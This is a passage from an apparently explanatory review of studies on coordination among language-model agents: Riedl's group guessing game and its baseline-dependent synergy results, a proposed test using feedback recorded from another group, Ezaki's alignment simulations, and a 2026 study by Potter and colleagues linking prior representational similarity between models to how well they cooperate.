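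- Another rearranged short blocks of rounds. According to the paper's appendix, the blocks moved together for all agents. This keeps the agents' guesses within each round matched, so it mainly tests whether the order of the rounds matters.
- A third used simulated agents that always guessed the midpoint of the remaining range. Because they all made the same guess, they usually alternated between too high and too low, and succeeded only if the target was divisible by the size of the group.

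The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. In an analysis that sorted the guesses into three bins, Riedl tested whether synergy was above zero after subtracting either a steady trend over time or the behaviour of the simulated agents. The p-values were:

| Condition | Trend subtracted | Simulated agents subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Persona and instruction to consider others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

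Riedl considers the comparison with simulated agents stricter and concludes that only agents told to consider others showed complementary behaviour that independent responses to feedback could not explain. Low statistical power may account for the value of 0.991, as Riedl suggests, but the two methods give opposite results in all three conditions, and a p-value of 0.025 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three conditions.

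Riedl got a clearer result by measuring how well the guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error. After bias correction, this value was well above zero for agents told to consider others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) and close to zero in the other conditions. However, three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best two, and the groups' success rates did not differ significantly between conditions.

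When agents are linked only by feedback, "coordination" can mean different things. If they all lower their guesses after hearing that the sum was too high, common input is enough to explain the change. If some always guess high and others always guess low, their characters may explain the difference. Agents influence one another only when one agent's guess changes the feedback and thereby what the others do next. In Riedl's game, this can happen only when the sum is close enough to the target for one guess to change the feedback.

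A direct test would give each group the feedback recorded from another group. The agents would still receive a realistic series of messages, but their guesses could not affect it. Any measure that stayed as high as it was with live feedback would not be detecting mutual influence. Adjusting statistically for live feedback is not a good substitute, because the agents' guesses affect that feedback.

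Ezaki and colleagues simulated agents moving around a circle and found that how the common input was presented could determine whether the agents aligned. With positive coupling, GPT-5.4 mini agents always aligned when they read a numerical summary, but never when they read a histogram of the others' positions. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents with the stronger coupling showed the reverse pattern, always aligning with a histogram and never with a numerical summary. The agents could affect one another equally in all these runs, so failing to align did not show that they had no influence on one another.

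### Similarity before interaction

Interacting models may also respond alike because they were already similar. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, measured the CKA between 23 open models on texts unrelated to any interaction. They then tested all 276 pairings, including each model with a copy of itself, on four games of cooperation and four creative tasks.

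Pairs with more similar internal states cooperated better. In one game, a model guessed its partner's secret word from a one-word hint, and the most similar pairs got about 66% more words right than the least similar ones. In the creative tasks, more similar pairs produced fewer distinct responses, with no consistent difference in quality.

Similarity still predicted cooperation after Potter and colleagues adjusted for whether the models were identical, came from the same family, used the same tokeniser or differed in size. It also did in separate analyses that adjusted for the gap in general ability. After they adjusted for how much the partners' choices differed, the link remained in two of the three games with numerical choices, but not in the third, where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The researchers could not assign similarity at random, so an unmeasured factor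 such as overlapping training data might explain both the similarity and the cooperation.

Prior similarity could also help explain why synchrony and social performance were correlated in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Two models that already represent text in similar ways should be easier to predict from each other when they read the same transcript, and they may also cooperate better. Prior similarity cannot be the only factor in synchrony, though, because Mistral 7B v0.2 had a lower synchrony score with a copy of itself than with Llama 3 8B. Researchers could measure each pair's CKA on unrelated texts and adjust the correlation for it, but they would need many more than six models to get a precise answer.
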